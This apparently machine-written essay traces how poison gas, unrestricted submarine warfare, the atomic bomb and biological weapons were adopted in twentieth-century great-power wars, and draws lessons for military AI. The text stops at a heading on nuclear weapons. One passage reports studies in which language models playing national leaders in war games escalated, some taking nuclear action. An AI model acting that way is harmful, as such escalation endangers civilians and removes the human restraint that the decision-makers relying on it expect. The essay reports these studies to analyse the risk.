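# How new military technologies have been adopted and used in major wars, and what this implies for AI

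## Background: what it means for a weapon to be adopted and used in a major war

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) in smaller wars. It is unclear which uses would appear in a war between great powers, such as the United States and China, how soon they would appear, and how much people would still decide for themselves. There is no direct evidence, because great powers have not fought one another on the scale of the world wars since 1945. Historians and political scientists can, however, draw on the record of older technologies in the wars of the twentieth century. Armies rushed some new weapons to the front, kept others in storage for a whole war, and needed decades to make much use of a few others.

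### Great powers and major wars

A great power is a state with the military strength and reach to contest any other state, such as Germany in 1914 or the United States and China today. Stuster (2023), in *Who Are You Calling a Great Power?*, sets a minimum standard, which is that the country could defend itself against any other well enough to force a war of attrition, even if it could not win. A stricter test, which Stuster takes from the political scientist Nuno Monteiro, also requires the ability to fight a sustained campaign in another region, unaided and at close to the level of the strongest state. According to Monteiro, only the United States passes. Russia is hard to classify today, and Stuster leaves it out despite its nuclear arsenal.

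A major war is a war in which great powers fight on opposing sides with a large part of their forces. Great powers have to be defined by their military strength, because, as Danilovic notes in *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, it is circular to define a great power as a state able to fight a major war and a major war as one that great powers fight. The definition requires a large part of their forces because a state in a border skirmish has little reason to use every weapon it has.

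*The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides, six of them after 1900.

| War | Great powers on opposing sides | Major war? |
|---|---|---|
| Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Russia; Japan | Arguable: one standard list has Japan as a great power only from 1905 |
| First World War, 1914–18 | Germany, Austria-Hungary; Britain, France, Russia, Italy, Japan, United States | Yes |
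| Changkufeng, 1938 | Soviet Union; Japan | No: a border battle |
| Nomonhan, 1939 | Soviet Union; Japan | No: short and limited |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | Germany, Italy, Japan; Britain, France, Soviet Union, United States | Yes |
| Korean War, 1950–53 | China; United States, Britain, France | Disputed |

Scholars disagree about whether the Korean War was a major war mostly because they disagree about whether China was a major power at the time. The Correlates of War project, whose data set on wars is the most widely used, counts China as a major power from 1950. The lists that Danilovic compares count it from 1945 or 1949, except for Kenneth Waltz's, which leaves China out because he recognised only two great powers in the Cold War. Jack Levy's 1983 list includes China from 1949, but Levy is more hesitant in *War and Peace* (2002), where he counts Korea only if China was already a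 major power when the war began. Siverson and Ward suspect that some scholars choose their list to suit their thesis, since leaving China out lets them treat the long peace after 1945 as unbroken.

Even on Waltz's list, though, great powers shot at each other in Korea. Soviet pilots flew combat missions against American aircraft from early November 1950, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*. Their jets carried North Korean or Chinese markings, and they had orders to speak only Korean phrases over the radio. The Americans and their allies did not bomb the jets' main base, because it was in China. Both sides were trying to keep the war small, which counts against calling it major. Whether to count Korea matters because the United States had atomic bombs throughout the war and dropped none, so including it adds a case of restraint to a very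 short list.

The list is short because great powers are few and have fought each other less and less often. Levy counts an average of one great-power war a decade over five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century, or five if Nomonhan and Korea are included. The wars also grew far deadlier as they became rarer. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives about two a century over the same five hundred years. This fivefold difference suggests how much the count depends on the definition. Wars between a great power and a weaker state, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, are much more common, but the stronger side can usually choose how much to commit to them.

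### Having, adopting and using a weapon

People who argue over whether a weapon "was used" often mean different things by it. A state can have a weapon for decades and never use it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing germ weapons. As 80,000 Hours notes, it never used them in combat.

An armed force has adopted a technology when it has the training, doctrine (the official teaching on how to fight), supply and units needed to use it, as well as the technology itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and saw the carrier as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed war at sea. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael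 Horowitz (2018) uses this example to warn the United States that the inventor of a technology such as AI can fall behind those who organise themselves around it. According to Princeton University Press's summary of Horowitz's earlier book on the spread of military innovations, a force needs both money and the capacity to change its recruiting, training and operations.

A weapon's first use in a war is the first time any side uses it against an enemy. For the tank, this came in September 1916, when Britain sent a few dozen into the Battle of the Somme. Each war has its own first use, and a weapon used in one war may not be used in the next.

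Even when a weapon is used on a large scale, it may not favour either side. When only one side had machine guns, they helped the attacker. In the First World War both sides had many of them, and together with barbed wire they helped produce the deadlock of the trenches. The usual example of a use that changed an outcome is the German campaign of 1940, in which tanks working closely with aircraft and infantry defeated France in six weeks, although France and Britain also had plenty of tanks. This example concerns the outcome of a campaign, since Germany lost the war.

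Tanks were first used on the Somme in 1916, 24 years before the campaigns of 1940. A forecast that AI "will be used" in a major war could be true of either stage, and so be of little use to a general. In 2018 Horowitz judged that military AI had not yet reached even the stage of the tank's first use, but that judgement is now out of date. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and the security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston 2026), it would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the top headquarters that direct American forces. Two months later its planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo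 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a headquarters counts as adoption because it gives a technology its own staff and commander, but it is not yet evidence of scale or effect in battle.

### Kinds of military AI

The word "weapon" doesn't fit AI well. Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and work by changing other technologies. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues for keeping the term "AI" out of the debate as far as possible, because an objection to one military system often doesn't apply to another. Five kinds of military AI are worth distinguishing here, though real systems overlap.

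Decision-support systems analyse data and propose targets or actions for people to approve. Armed forces have had them since the 1970s, at first as decision trees that experts built by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir software product that combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, identifies objects such as vehicles, and alerts operators when conditions they have set are met. They note that much of what the public knows about it comes from Palantir's marketing. Language models are starting to be used for the same work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Pentagon contracts with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI that July, for purposes that include planning and targeting. American forces used AI decision-support systems in the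 2026 war on Iran. A major war would test how well people can check what these systems propose. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may run faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This follows the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls the directive the source of the most cited definition, but adds that there is still no accepted test for whether a given machine qualifies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same lack of agreement as the Pentagon builds AI into its weapons. What soldiers call last-mile targeting shows the problem. Suppose a drone pilot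 picks out a tank, jamming cuts the radio link, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. A person chose the target, but nobody could have called off the strike after the link was cut. Two observers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether an army had used an autonomous weapon. Despite this uncertainty, a US Senate panel approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

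In cyber operations, AI can look for flaws in an enemy's software, write code to exploit them, or defend against such attacks. States break into each other's networks in peacetime and seldom admit it. AI would therefore very probably be used for cyber operations in a major war, but the preparations would have begun before the war, and outsiders might not learn of its use until years later.

Logistics and analysis cover routine work such as routing supplies, predicting which parts will fail, sorting satellite images and processing paperwork. Few people argue that armies should avoid these uses, and adoption depends on whether the tools work and whether the organisation changes its habits to suit them. However, these uses can also help with targeting. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of public attitudes in nine countries, includes an item about the military using AI to find enemy supply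 routes in satellite images. The survey treats such uses as non-lethal, but the military could also bomb the routes it finds.

The word "used" most needs defining when AI supports nuclear command. The US plan for linking the sensors and headquarters of all its services, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to organise and interpret incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command and communications. AI could therefore shape what a leader sees in a nuclear crisis even if no one has given it the decision to launch. A government might sincerely rule out automatic launch and still accept AI in its warning systems.

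### Why the question matters for catastrophic risk

Nuclear command also concerns people who study global catastrophes. The Second World War killed some 66 million people, and the next war between great powers could be worse. The 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or lasting damage to humanity's prospects) within a century at between 0.05% and 2%. These are personal estimates based on little historical data. If great powers had a constant 2% chance of going to war each year, or about two wars a century, the probability of eighty years without one would be 0.98 to the power of 80, or about one in five. The peace since 1945 is therefore only weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

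AI could add to the danger both before and during a war. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI may be tempted to strike first, and fighting at machine speed leaves less time to negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study escalated, and most occasionally took violent or even nuclear action. A 2025 study of twelve newer models had similar results. Those models are all old now, and a war game with invented countries is weak evidence about what a real command would let its software do. But if systems that armies relied on still behaved this way, the uses those armies had allowed would matter a great deal.

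### Three readings of the record

Three views of how armed forces treat new technology compete to explain the history, and each leads to a different expectation about AI.

- Major wars bring useful weapons into use: a state that fears defeat will employ whatever it believes will help, as with poison gas in 1915 and the atomic bomb in 1945.
- Restraint can hold: states at war sometimes leave a useful weapon unused, for fear of reprisal in kind (an answer with the same weapon), because of a taboo (a shared belief that its use is illegitimate whatever its military value), or because their own services do not want it.
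- Adoption is slow and depends on organisations and industry: what a force can do with a technology in wartime rests on training, doctrine and production that take years to build.

The views are compatible on some points. Someone can believe that generals will badly want AI and also that they will not have it working in time. The sharpest disagreement is over the Second World War, in which Germany and Britain did not use gas on the battlefield but attacked merchant ships with submarines and cities with bombers. Gas may have been an exception with special causes, or it may prove that restraint can survive a fight for national survival. People also disagree about how much anyone can learn by counting past weapons when there have been so few major wars, and about whether whatever restrained the use of gas would work on software, which is much harder to see and define. The remaining questions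 are how quickly armies under pressure can adopt a new technology once fighting has started, and whether they would rely on a system they do not fully trust.

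## The view that major wars bring useful weapons into use

A state that loses a major war can lose its territory, its government and sometimes its existence. The First World War brought down the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires. The penalty for breaking a weapons treaty is small by comparison, and the state may never face it. People who think that major wars bring useful weapons into use therefore expect legal and moral objections to affect how long leaders hesitate and what excuse they give, but rarely whether they use the weapon.

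In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, reviews past attempts to limit weapons. Its findings support much of this view. It concludes that a weapon's military value matters more than anything else in whether states will give it up. During war, it finds, armies hold back because they fear enemy reprisal, and international disapproval does little to restrain them. But it doesn't think military value explains everything. Few states have used gas since the First World War, even though the mere threat of it gives a real advantage by forcing the enemy to fight in masks.

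The case for the view rests mainly on gas in 1915, submarines in 1917 and the atomic bomb in 1945.

### Poison gas, 1914–18

Governments agreed to limit gas weapons before anyone had a useful one. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, they promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars among the parties, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the war. Germany and France were parties, and Britain joined the agreement in August 1907 (FCDO 1907). The Hague conventions on land war also prohibited poison and poisoned weapons, but most lawyers who commented on that rule before 1914 were thinking of poisoned wells and food.

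Both sides began with irritants, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes in the first volume of *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1971). French soldiers used tear-gas cartridges and grenades of a type the Paris police already had. On 27 October 1914 the Germans fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle, but the French apparently noticed nothing unusual. (*Gas Warfare*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, gives the British as the target but agrees that the shells failed.) On 31 January 1915 the Germans fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów in Poland, but the weather was too cold for enough of the liquid to evaporate.

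The British army also considered a chemical irritant that winter. It thought the chemical too mild to break the Hague rules, but turned it down for fear that the Germans would copy it and retaliate. This restraint lasted about six months.

By then trenches ran from Switzerland to the sea. Germany had nearly used up its pre-war stock of high explosives, and the British blockade had cut off the Chilean nitrates it needed to make more. According to SIPRI, gas was meant to reach men whom shells could not, rather than to replace explosives. The chemist Fritz Haber, who ran the development work, proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders in the front trenches and letting the wind carry it across. Local commanders were unenthusiastic, and the high command refused them extra troops to exploit a success. SIPRI concludes that the high command saw the attack as a trial of an experimental weapon. Erich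 von Falkenhayn, chief of the general staff, later described it as cover for moving troops to the Eastern Front.

At five in the afternoon on 22 April 1915, after weeks of waiting for the right wind, German troops released chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front north of Ypres in Belgium. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) puts the amount at 150 tonnes, and SIPRI puts it at 180. The French reservists and Algerian troops in the path of the gas fled, leaving a gap of eight or nine kilometres in the line. The German infantry walked a few hundred yards behind the cloud and dug in at dusk, as their doctrine required.

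Nobody knows how many people the gas killed at Ypres. An early British author reported at least 5,000 dead. A German writer gave the same number, then withdrew it in 1934, saying the Allies had multiplied their losses by five for propaganda. British medical units recorded about 7,000 gas cases and 350 deaths, but their count leaves out men who died before reaching an aid post. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) puts the toll at 1,000 or more dead and 4,000 injured.

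The 1899 declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could say that releasing gas from cylinders complied with its letter. Renn's introduction to the same 2017 book lists this among the loopholes that people used after the war to justify their actions. The loophole was probably a convenience, since SIPRI's account gives technical reasons for choosing cylinders: shells were scarce and held too little gas. Once both sides were firing gas shells, they needed a different excuse. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* describes the argument that a shell's fragments can also wound, so spreading gas is not its "sole object".

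German writers also defended the use of chlorine as a reprisal for French tear gas, a claim modern historians reject, and by appeal to "military necessity", the doctrine that in an emergency the needs of war override the law. In a chapter of the book that Renn introduces, the legal historian Miloš Vec finds very little evidence that the law affected the decision at the time. Haber testified in 1923 that Falkenhayn had personally checked that gas was legal, but no document from 1915 confirms it. Vec was more surprised by how little the victims protested. The British commander, Sir John French, complained in a dispatch that Germany had broken its Hague commitments, and some politicians expressed outrage. But France seems to have made no official protest, and the first formal appeal against gas that Vec found came from the Red Cross in February 1918, after the Allies had been using gas for more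 than two years.

The British cabinet took several meetings to approve retaliating with gas, but the generals were keener. In June 1915 Sir John French asked for a tenth of his future artillery shells to carry chemicals. Douglas Haig, whose First Army was to attack at Loos in northern France, thought the attack should not go ahead without gas, because otherwise he would have to advance on a narrow front under concentrated fire. On 25 September the British opened about 5,500 cylinders in an almost dead calm. On the right of the attack the gas helped two divisions advance, and Falkenhayn admitted that the British had taken his foremost positions along twelve kilometres. Elsewhere the gas lingered or drifted back into the British trenches, where it injured some 2,500 men and killed between seven and ten. Over three weeks the British lost 59,000 men at Loos without breaking through.

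After that, chemists on each side tried to defeat the other side's masks. In June 1915 Britain issued 2.5 million flannel hoods soaked in a solution that neutralised chlorine. In December Germany released phosgene, which is about six times as poisonous as chlorine, but the British had already prepared an improved hood against it. The French put phosgene into artillery shells in February 1916 and used them to defend Verdun, which made gas much less dependent on the wind. By early 1917 every British soldier had a respirator with a charcoal filter. Then in July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, an oily liquid that burns the skin through clothing and can stay on the ground for days. In three weeks it injured more British soldiers than all the earlier gas attacks together. German dye factories quickly switched to making it, but France needed nine months to build the plant and Britain fourteen,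 and both used mustard gas as soon as they had it.

The amount of gas used in battle rose from 3,600 tons in 1915 to 59,000 tons in 1918. These figures are estimates by Colonel A. M. Prentiss of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which SIPRI reproduces.

| | Gas it used (tons) | Gas casualties it suffered | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 52,000 | 200,000 | 9,000 |
| France | 26,000 | 190,000 | 8,000 |
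| British Empire | 14,000 | 189,000 | 8,100 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7,900 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Italy | 6,300 | 60,000 | 4,600 |
| Russia | 4,700 | 475,000 | 56,000 |
| United States | 1,000 | 73,000 | 1,500 |
| All, including smaller states | 113,000 | about 1.3 million | about 91,000 |

Only the British and American figures for gas casualties in the First World War rest on decent records. The Russian figures are the least reliable. For one attack in May 1915, Soviet sources give 1,101 deaths and other writers give up to 6,000. But the Russian figures can't explain all of the difference between Jones's total of about half a million casualties and Prentiss's, which is over 800,000 even without Russia.

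The disagreement affects how useful gas looks. By Prentiss's figures, a ton of gas caused eleven or twelve casualties and a ton of high explosive about five. If Jones is right, a ton of gas caused between four and five, which is no better than high explosive. ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, an essay on a military history blog, argues that a cheap mask protects a soldier against gas far better than anything he can carry protects him against explosives, and that modern armies gave gas up because it didn't work well enough. By either estimate, gas killed a small share of those it injured, about 3% in the British medical records. But an injured soldier still leaves the line and needs other people to look after him.

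Gas did not decide the First World War, but by 1918 the armies on the Western and Italian fronts were using as much of it as their factories could make. So the view has to be that major wars bring into use the weapons leaders believe are useful, which is easier to defend but harder to test. It also has to account for Mesopotamia, where the British and the Turks fought for years without using gas, though the British kept gas shells at Basra in case the Turks used it first. Gas may have been of little use there, which would fit the view, but fear of reprisal explains its absence at least as well.

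### Submarines against merchant ships, 1915–17

The law on attacking merchant ships was older and clearer than the law on gas. Under the prize rules, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it, and get everyone on board to safety before sinking it. A submarine could follow these rules, but poorly, because it had to surface, where a single shell might sink it, and it had no room for prisoners and no spare sailors to take a captured ship into port. CNAS counts submarines among the weapons whose limits states accepted but then found hard to keep to in wartime.

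On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. From 18 February its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships there without guaranteeing the safety of crews or passengers, and neutral ships would enter at their own risk. Germany called the policy a reprisal for the British blockade, which was stopping food as well as arms. Germany had only about thirty submarines, and few could be on patrol at once.

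The United States, still neutral, answered that it would hold Germany responsible for American ships and lives. On 7 May a submarine torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. After another liner, the *Arabic*, was sunk in August, Germany promised to stop sinking passenger liners without warning. In March 1916 a submarine hit the *Sussex*, a Channel ferry. President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off relations, and on 4 May Germany promised to observe the prize rules for all merchant ships. It largely kept this promise for the next nine months, although its admirals were sure that Germany was losing the war because of it.

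By the end of 1916, Verdun and the Somme had cost Germany hundreds of thousands of men, the blockade and a failed potato harvest had left civilians eating turnips, and the Allies had rejected its offer of peace talks. Germany also had more than a hundred submarines. On 22 December Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, sent the army command a memorandum arguing that unrestricted submarine attacks could end the war in five months.

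Holtzendorff calculated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, of which some 3 million were neutral. If submarines no longer had to follow the prize rules, he expected them to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months. He also expected them to frighten away at least two-fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million tons. Britain would then lose 4.2 million tons, or 39% of the total, and he did not think it could carry on after that. If the campaign began by 1 February, he believed Britain would have to ask for peace before the 1917 harvest. He thought the campaign would probably bring war with the United States, but that American troops could not arrive in time to matter.

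On 9 January 1917 the Kaiser approved the plan for unrestricted submarine warfare. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted it because he expected it to bring the Americans into the war, but he gave way once the generals backed the navy. The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

As Holtzendorff had predicted, sinkings averaged more than 600,000 tons a month over the first six months, with a peak of well over 800,000 in April. But he was wrong about Britain, which cut unnecessary imports, grew more grain, and from May began to gather its ships into escorted convoys. Nearly two million American soldiers were in France by the time Germany asked for an armistice.

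This is the best of the three cases for the claim that fear of defeat overrides restraint. The weapon and the law had hardly changed since May 1916, but Germany had more submarines and much less time. Its leaders accepted a war with another great power because they expected to lose slowly if they did nothing. The case also shows that wartime judgements of a weapon's usefulness can be very wrong, especially when they come from the service that owns it. But the threat of American intervention had restrained Germany for long stretches of two years, so Germany limited its use of even a useful weapon while the consequences seemed too severe.

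### The atomic bomb, 1945

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, on 6 August. That bomb had a different, untested design, and parts of it left San Francisco by ship within hours of the test. The Hiroshima bomb had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year. A second bomb hit Nagasaki on 9 August.

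It is hard to tell when anyone decided to use the atomic bomb on Japan. The American government had begun the project because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, and the work went on with Japan as the target. That month the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists, mainly to advise on postwar atomic policy. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Its members had discussed a harmless demonstration the day before, mostly over lunch, but thought it could go wrong in too many ways. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later changed his mind and asked for a warning.

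The fullest argument against using the bomb came from scientists on the project in Chicago. James Franck, who had served in Haber's gas unit in the First World War, chaired their committee. The Franck Report of 11 June argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons and set off an arms race. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. It also pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but was not using them, and that the American public would disapprove if it did. Four senior scientists who advised the Interim Committee, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

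The order went out on 25 July, the day before the Allies publicly demanded that Japan surrender. It told the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed, and to drop more as they became ready. The attack on Nagasaki therefore needed no new order, and officers on the spot brought it forward by two days because of the forecast. President Harry Truman intervened most clearly on 10 August, when he told the military to drop no more bombs without his permission. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. The timing fits this account better than the one Stimson gave in 1947, in which the government had weighed the bomb carefully against an invasion of Japan.

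The bombing of Japanese cities had already removed much of the scruple about killing civilians, and many of the people involved saw the atomic bomb as a more efficient way to destroy cities, which the air force was already doing every week. On the night of 9 March 1945 American bombers burned down a large part of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. By August they had burned more than sixty cities. The army kept a few cities off the list so that the new bomb would have undamaged targets. In June Stimson told Truman he worried that the air force might leave nothing standing to show the bomb's strength on.

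Japan also could not retaliate in kind. It was nowhere near building an atomic bomb, and its bombers could not reach American cities. The British generals who turned down an irritant in 1914 had to consider retaliation, but Truman's advisers did not. No state has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945, and for most of that time any state that did so would have had to consider nuclear retaliation.

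The atomic bomb is in one respect an awkward case for the view, because the United States was not afraid of losing in August 1945. It wanted to end the war quickly, before the invasion it had planned for November, and some officials also hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The case shows that a winning side will use a terrible new weapon if the gain looks large and the enemy can't respond in kind, but it is little evidence of what a desperate side would do.

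### The argument applied to AI

The best-known version of this argument as applied to AI comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and is now a vice president at CNAS. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he said he worries that competition will push armies to hand decisions to machines, though he doesn't think they want to. Senior American officers usually say that people should stay "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack, but official policy doesn't require it.

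Machines already make some of these decisions. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air-defence systems with an automatic mode. Once a sailor switches it on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself. Ships need this mode because several missiles may arrive from different directions and leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Scharre expects machines to make such decisions across more of the battlefield over several decades. Thousands of drones on each side could coordinate their attacks and react to one another. Software could give separate orders to each of ten thousand drones. No human commander could do that with ten thousand soldiers, which is one reason armies have platoons, companies and battalions. People could change the drones' general instructions but could not step in during the fighting.

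An army that waited for human approval would then lose to one that did not. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Scharre compares this to the stock market, where trading programs act in milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden crashes. Exchanges now stop trading automatically when prices move too sharply. War has no such safeguard, so Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it.

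The history above gives this argument some support. A rule that a person must approve every attack resembles the prize rules, because both require a pause, and the pause is most dangerous when the enemy is close. Gas and bombing both escalated in steps, from tear gas to chlorine and from burning cities to destroying them with one bomb. Automation could escalate in the same way, from software that steers a drone over its last few hundred metres to software that also picks the target. If an army had its systems, targets and orders ready, it might not need a separate decision to let the software act alone, just as nobody made a separate decision to bomb Nagasaki.

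Put as a series of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. In a major war, leaders will employ whatever they believe gives them an important advantage, whatever they promised in peacetime.
2. Weapons and software that act without waiting for a person will give such an advantage, because the gain in speed outweighs the extra mistakes.
3. Each side will expect the other to use them, and will be unable to check that it isn't.
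4. Fear of reprisal in kind will not hold either side back, since each expects the enemy to automate whatever it does itself.

If all four are true, people will lose control of individual attacks wherever speed decides the outcome.

The record supports the first premise well, though Germany's restraint in 1915 and 1916 shows that leaders also consider the drawbacks of using a weapon. The third is plausible, because it is harder to tell whether a person approved a drone strike than whether a shell contained gas. The fourth depends on the third, and could fail early in a war, when each side might still hope that the other would hold back, as the British did over irritants in the winter of 1914.

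The second premise is the most open to doubt. Speed helps most where reaction time is the bottleneck, as in missile defence, and possibly in cyber operations, where Scharre expects the fastest adoption because armies don't have to move anything physical. An offensive, by contrast, takes days or weeks to supply with fuel, ammunition and troops, so saving a minute on a decision may gain very little. Automated systems also make mistakes. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and an army whose software did this often would be harming its own forces, as the British did with gas at Loos. Scharre, too, thinks that human judgement may stay valuable even if AI becomes better at many tasks, and says that armies can choose how they use the technology. However, the estimate of several decades is more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

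It might also make little difference if the premise were false, because leaders act on what they expect a weapon to do, and neither side can test its software against the other's until they fight. A general staff might take people out of decisions because of a forecast as mistaken as Holtzendorff's, and by the time it discovered the mistake, the enemy would probably have taken people out of its decisions too.

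## The view that restraint can hold

Germany restricted its submarine attacks for long stretches of 1915 and 1916 because it feared American intervention, although its admirals badly wanted to use the submarines freely. People who think restraint can hold consider this typical. They agree that leaders in a major war look for every advantage. But using a weapon also has drawbacks, such as retaliation in kind, lost allies or disgust at home, and leaders who expect these to outweigh the gain will not use it. Their evidence comes from biological weapons, from the nuclear weapons that nobody has used in war since 1945, and from a few treaties that armies have mostly kept.

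### Biological weapons

In the First World War Germany used disease as a weapon, but only against animals. Armies moved guns and supplies with horses and mules, and the Allies bought hundreds of thousands of them from neutral countries. From 1915 German agents tried to infect these animals with anthrax and with glanders, a bacterial disease of horses. Anton Dilger, an American-born doctor, grew the bacteria in a house outside Washington, and dockworkers paid by Germany took the bacteria to the animal pens at Baltimore and other ports. Other agents worked in Argentina, Norway, Romania and Spain. Nobody knows how many animals they killed, but the Allies never ran short of horses and mules. A German army doctor reportedly proposed dropping plague bacteria on British ports, but his superiors refused, even though German troops were using the poison gases chlorine and phosgene at the time.

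The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas and germs in war. Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970, and built the largest germ-warfare programme of the Second World War. Unit 731, under the army doctor Ishii Shirō, had its headquarters at Pingfan, near Harbin in occupied Manchuria. Unit 100, near Changchun, worked on diseases of animals and crops, and Unit 1644 worked in Nanjing. Doctors at Pingfan deliberately infected prisoners and killed at least 3,000, according to testimony at a Soviet trial of Japanese officers in 1949.

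The units also attacked Chinese towns. In October 1940 a Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the port of Ningbo, and about a hundred people died in the outbreak. Changde, in Hunan province, suffered a similar attack in November 1941. In the summer of 1942, during a campaign in Zhejiang and Jiangxi, Japanese troops contaminated wells and food with cholera, typhoid and other diseases, then advanced into some of the same areas. A Japanese prisoner later told the Americans that more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers had fallen ill and at least 1,700 had died.

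Estimates of Chinese deaths from these attacks run from tens of thousands to more than half a million. The highest figures include the long epidemics that followed, in a country where war and hunger were already spreading disease. Counting only deaths in outbreaks that investigators can tie to a particular attack would give a much lower figure than any of these estimates. Japan blew up the Pingfan buildings and burned many records in August 1945, and the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in return for their data.

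Japan was more careful with enemies that might retaliate in kind, which China could not do. Men from Unit 731 reportedly contaminated a river during the fighting with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan in 1939, but Japan made no large germ attack on Soviet or American forces. In March 1945 the chief of the army staff, Umezu Yoshijirō, reportedly vetoed a plan to spread plague on the American west coast.

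Britain tested anthrax on sheep in 1942 on Gruinard, a Scottish island that stayed contaminated for more than forty years. It also made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax spores, to kill German livestock if Germany used biological weapons first. Germany did not, and Hitler had forbidden offensive work on them. In 1944 Britain ordered anthrax bombs from the United States, but the American factory was still testing its equipment when the war ended. Only the cattle cakes were a real case of restraint, because the bombs were never ready to use.

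The United States had much better germ weapons by 1969, when President Richard Nixon gave them up. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. The treaty has no inspectors, and, as CNAS notes, a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

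The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that passed as a civilian drug business and, together with the military sites, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

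The convention therefore failed to stop a great power from making germ weapons in secret. No one knows whether it would have stopped the Soviet Union from using them, because the Soviet Union fought no major war after signing. Armies also gave up little by not using germs, which take days to act, depend on the weather, and can infect the army that spreads them, as Japan discovered in 1942. The record suggests that armies hesitate to use a weapon they can't control, especially against an enemy that could use it too, but it is weak evidence about weapons that generals trust.

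### Nuclear weapons since 1945

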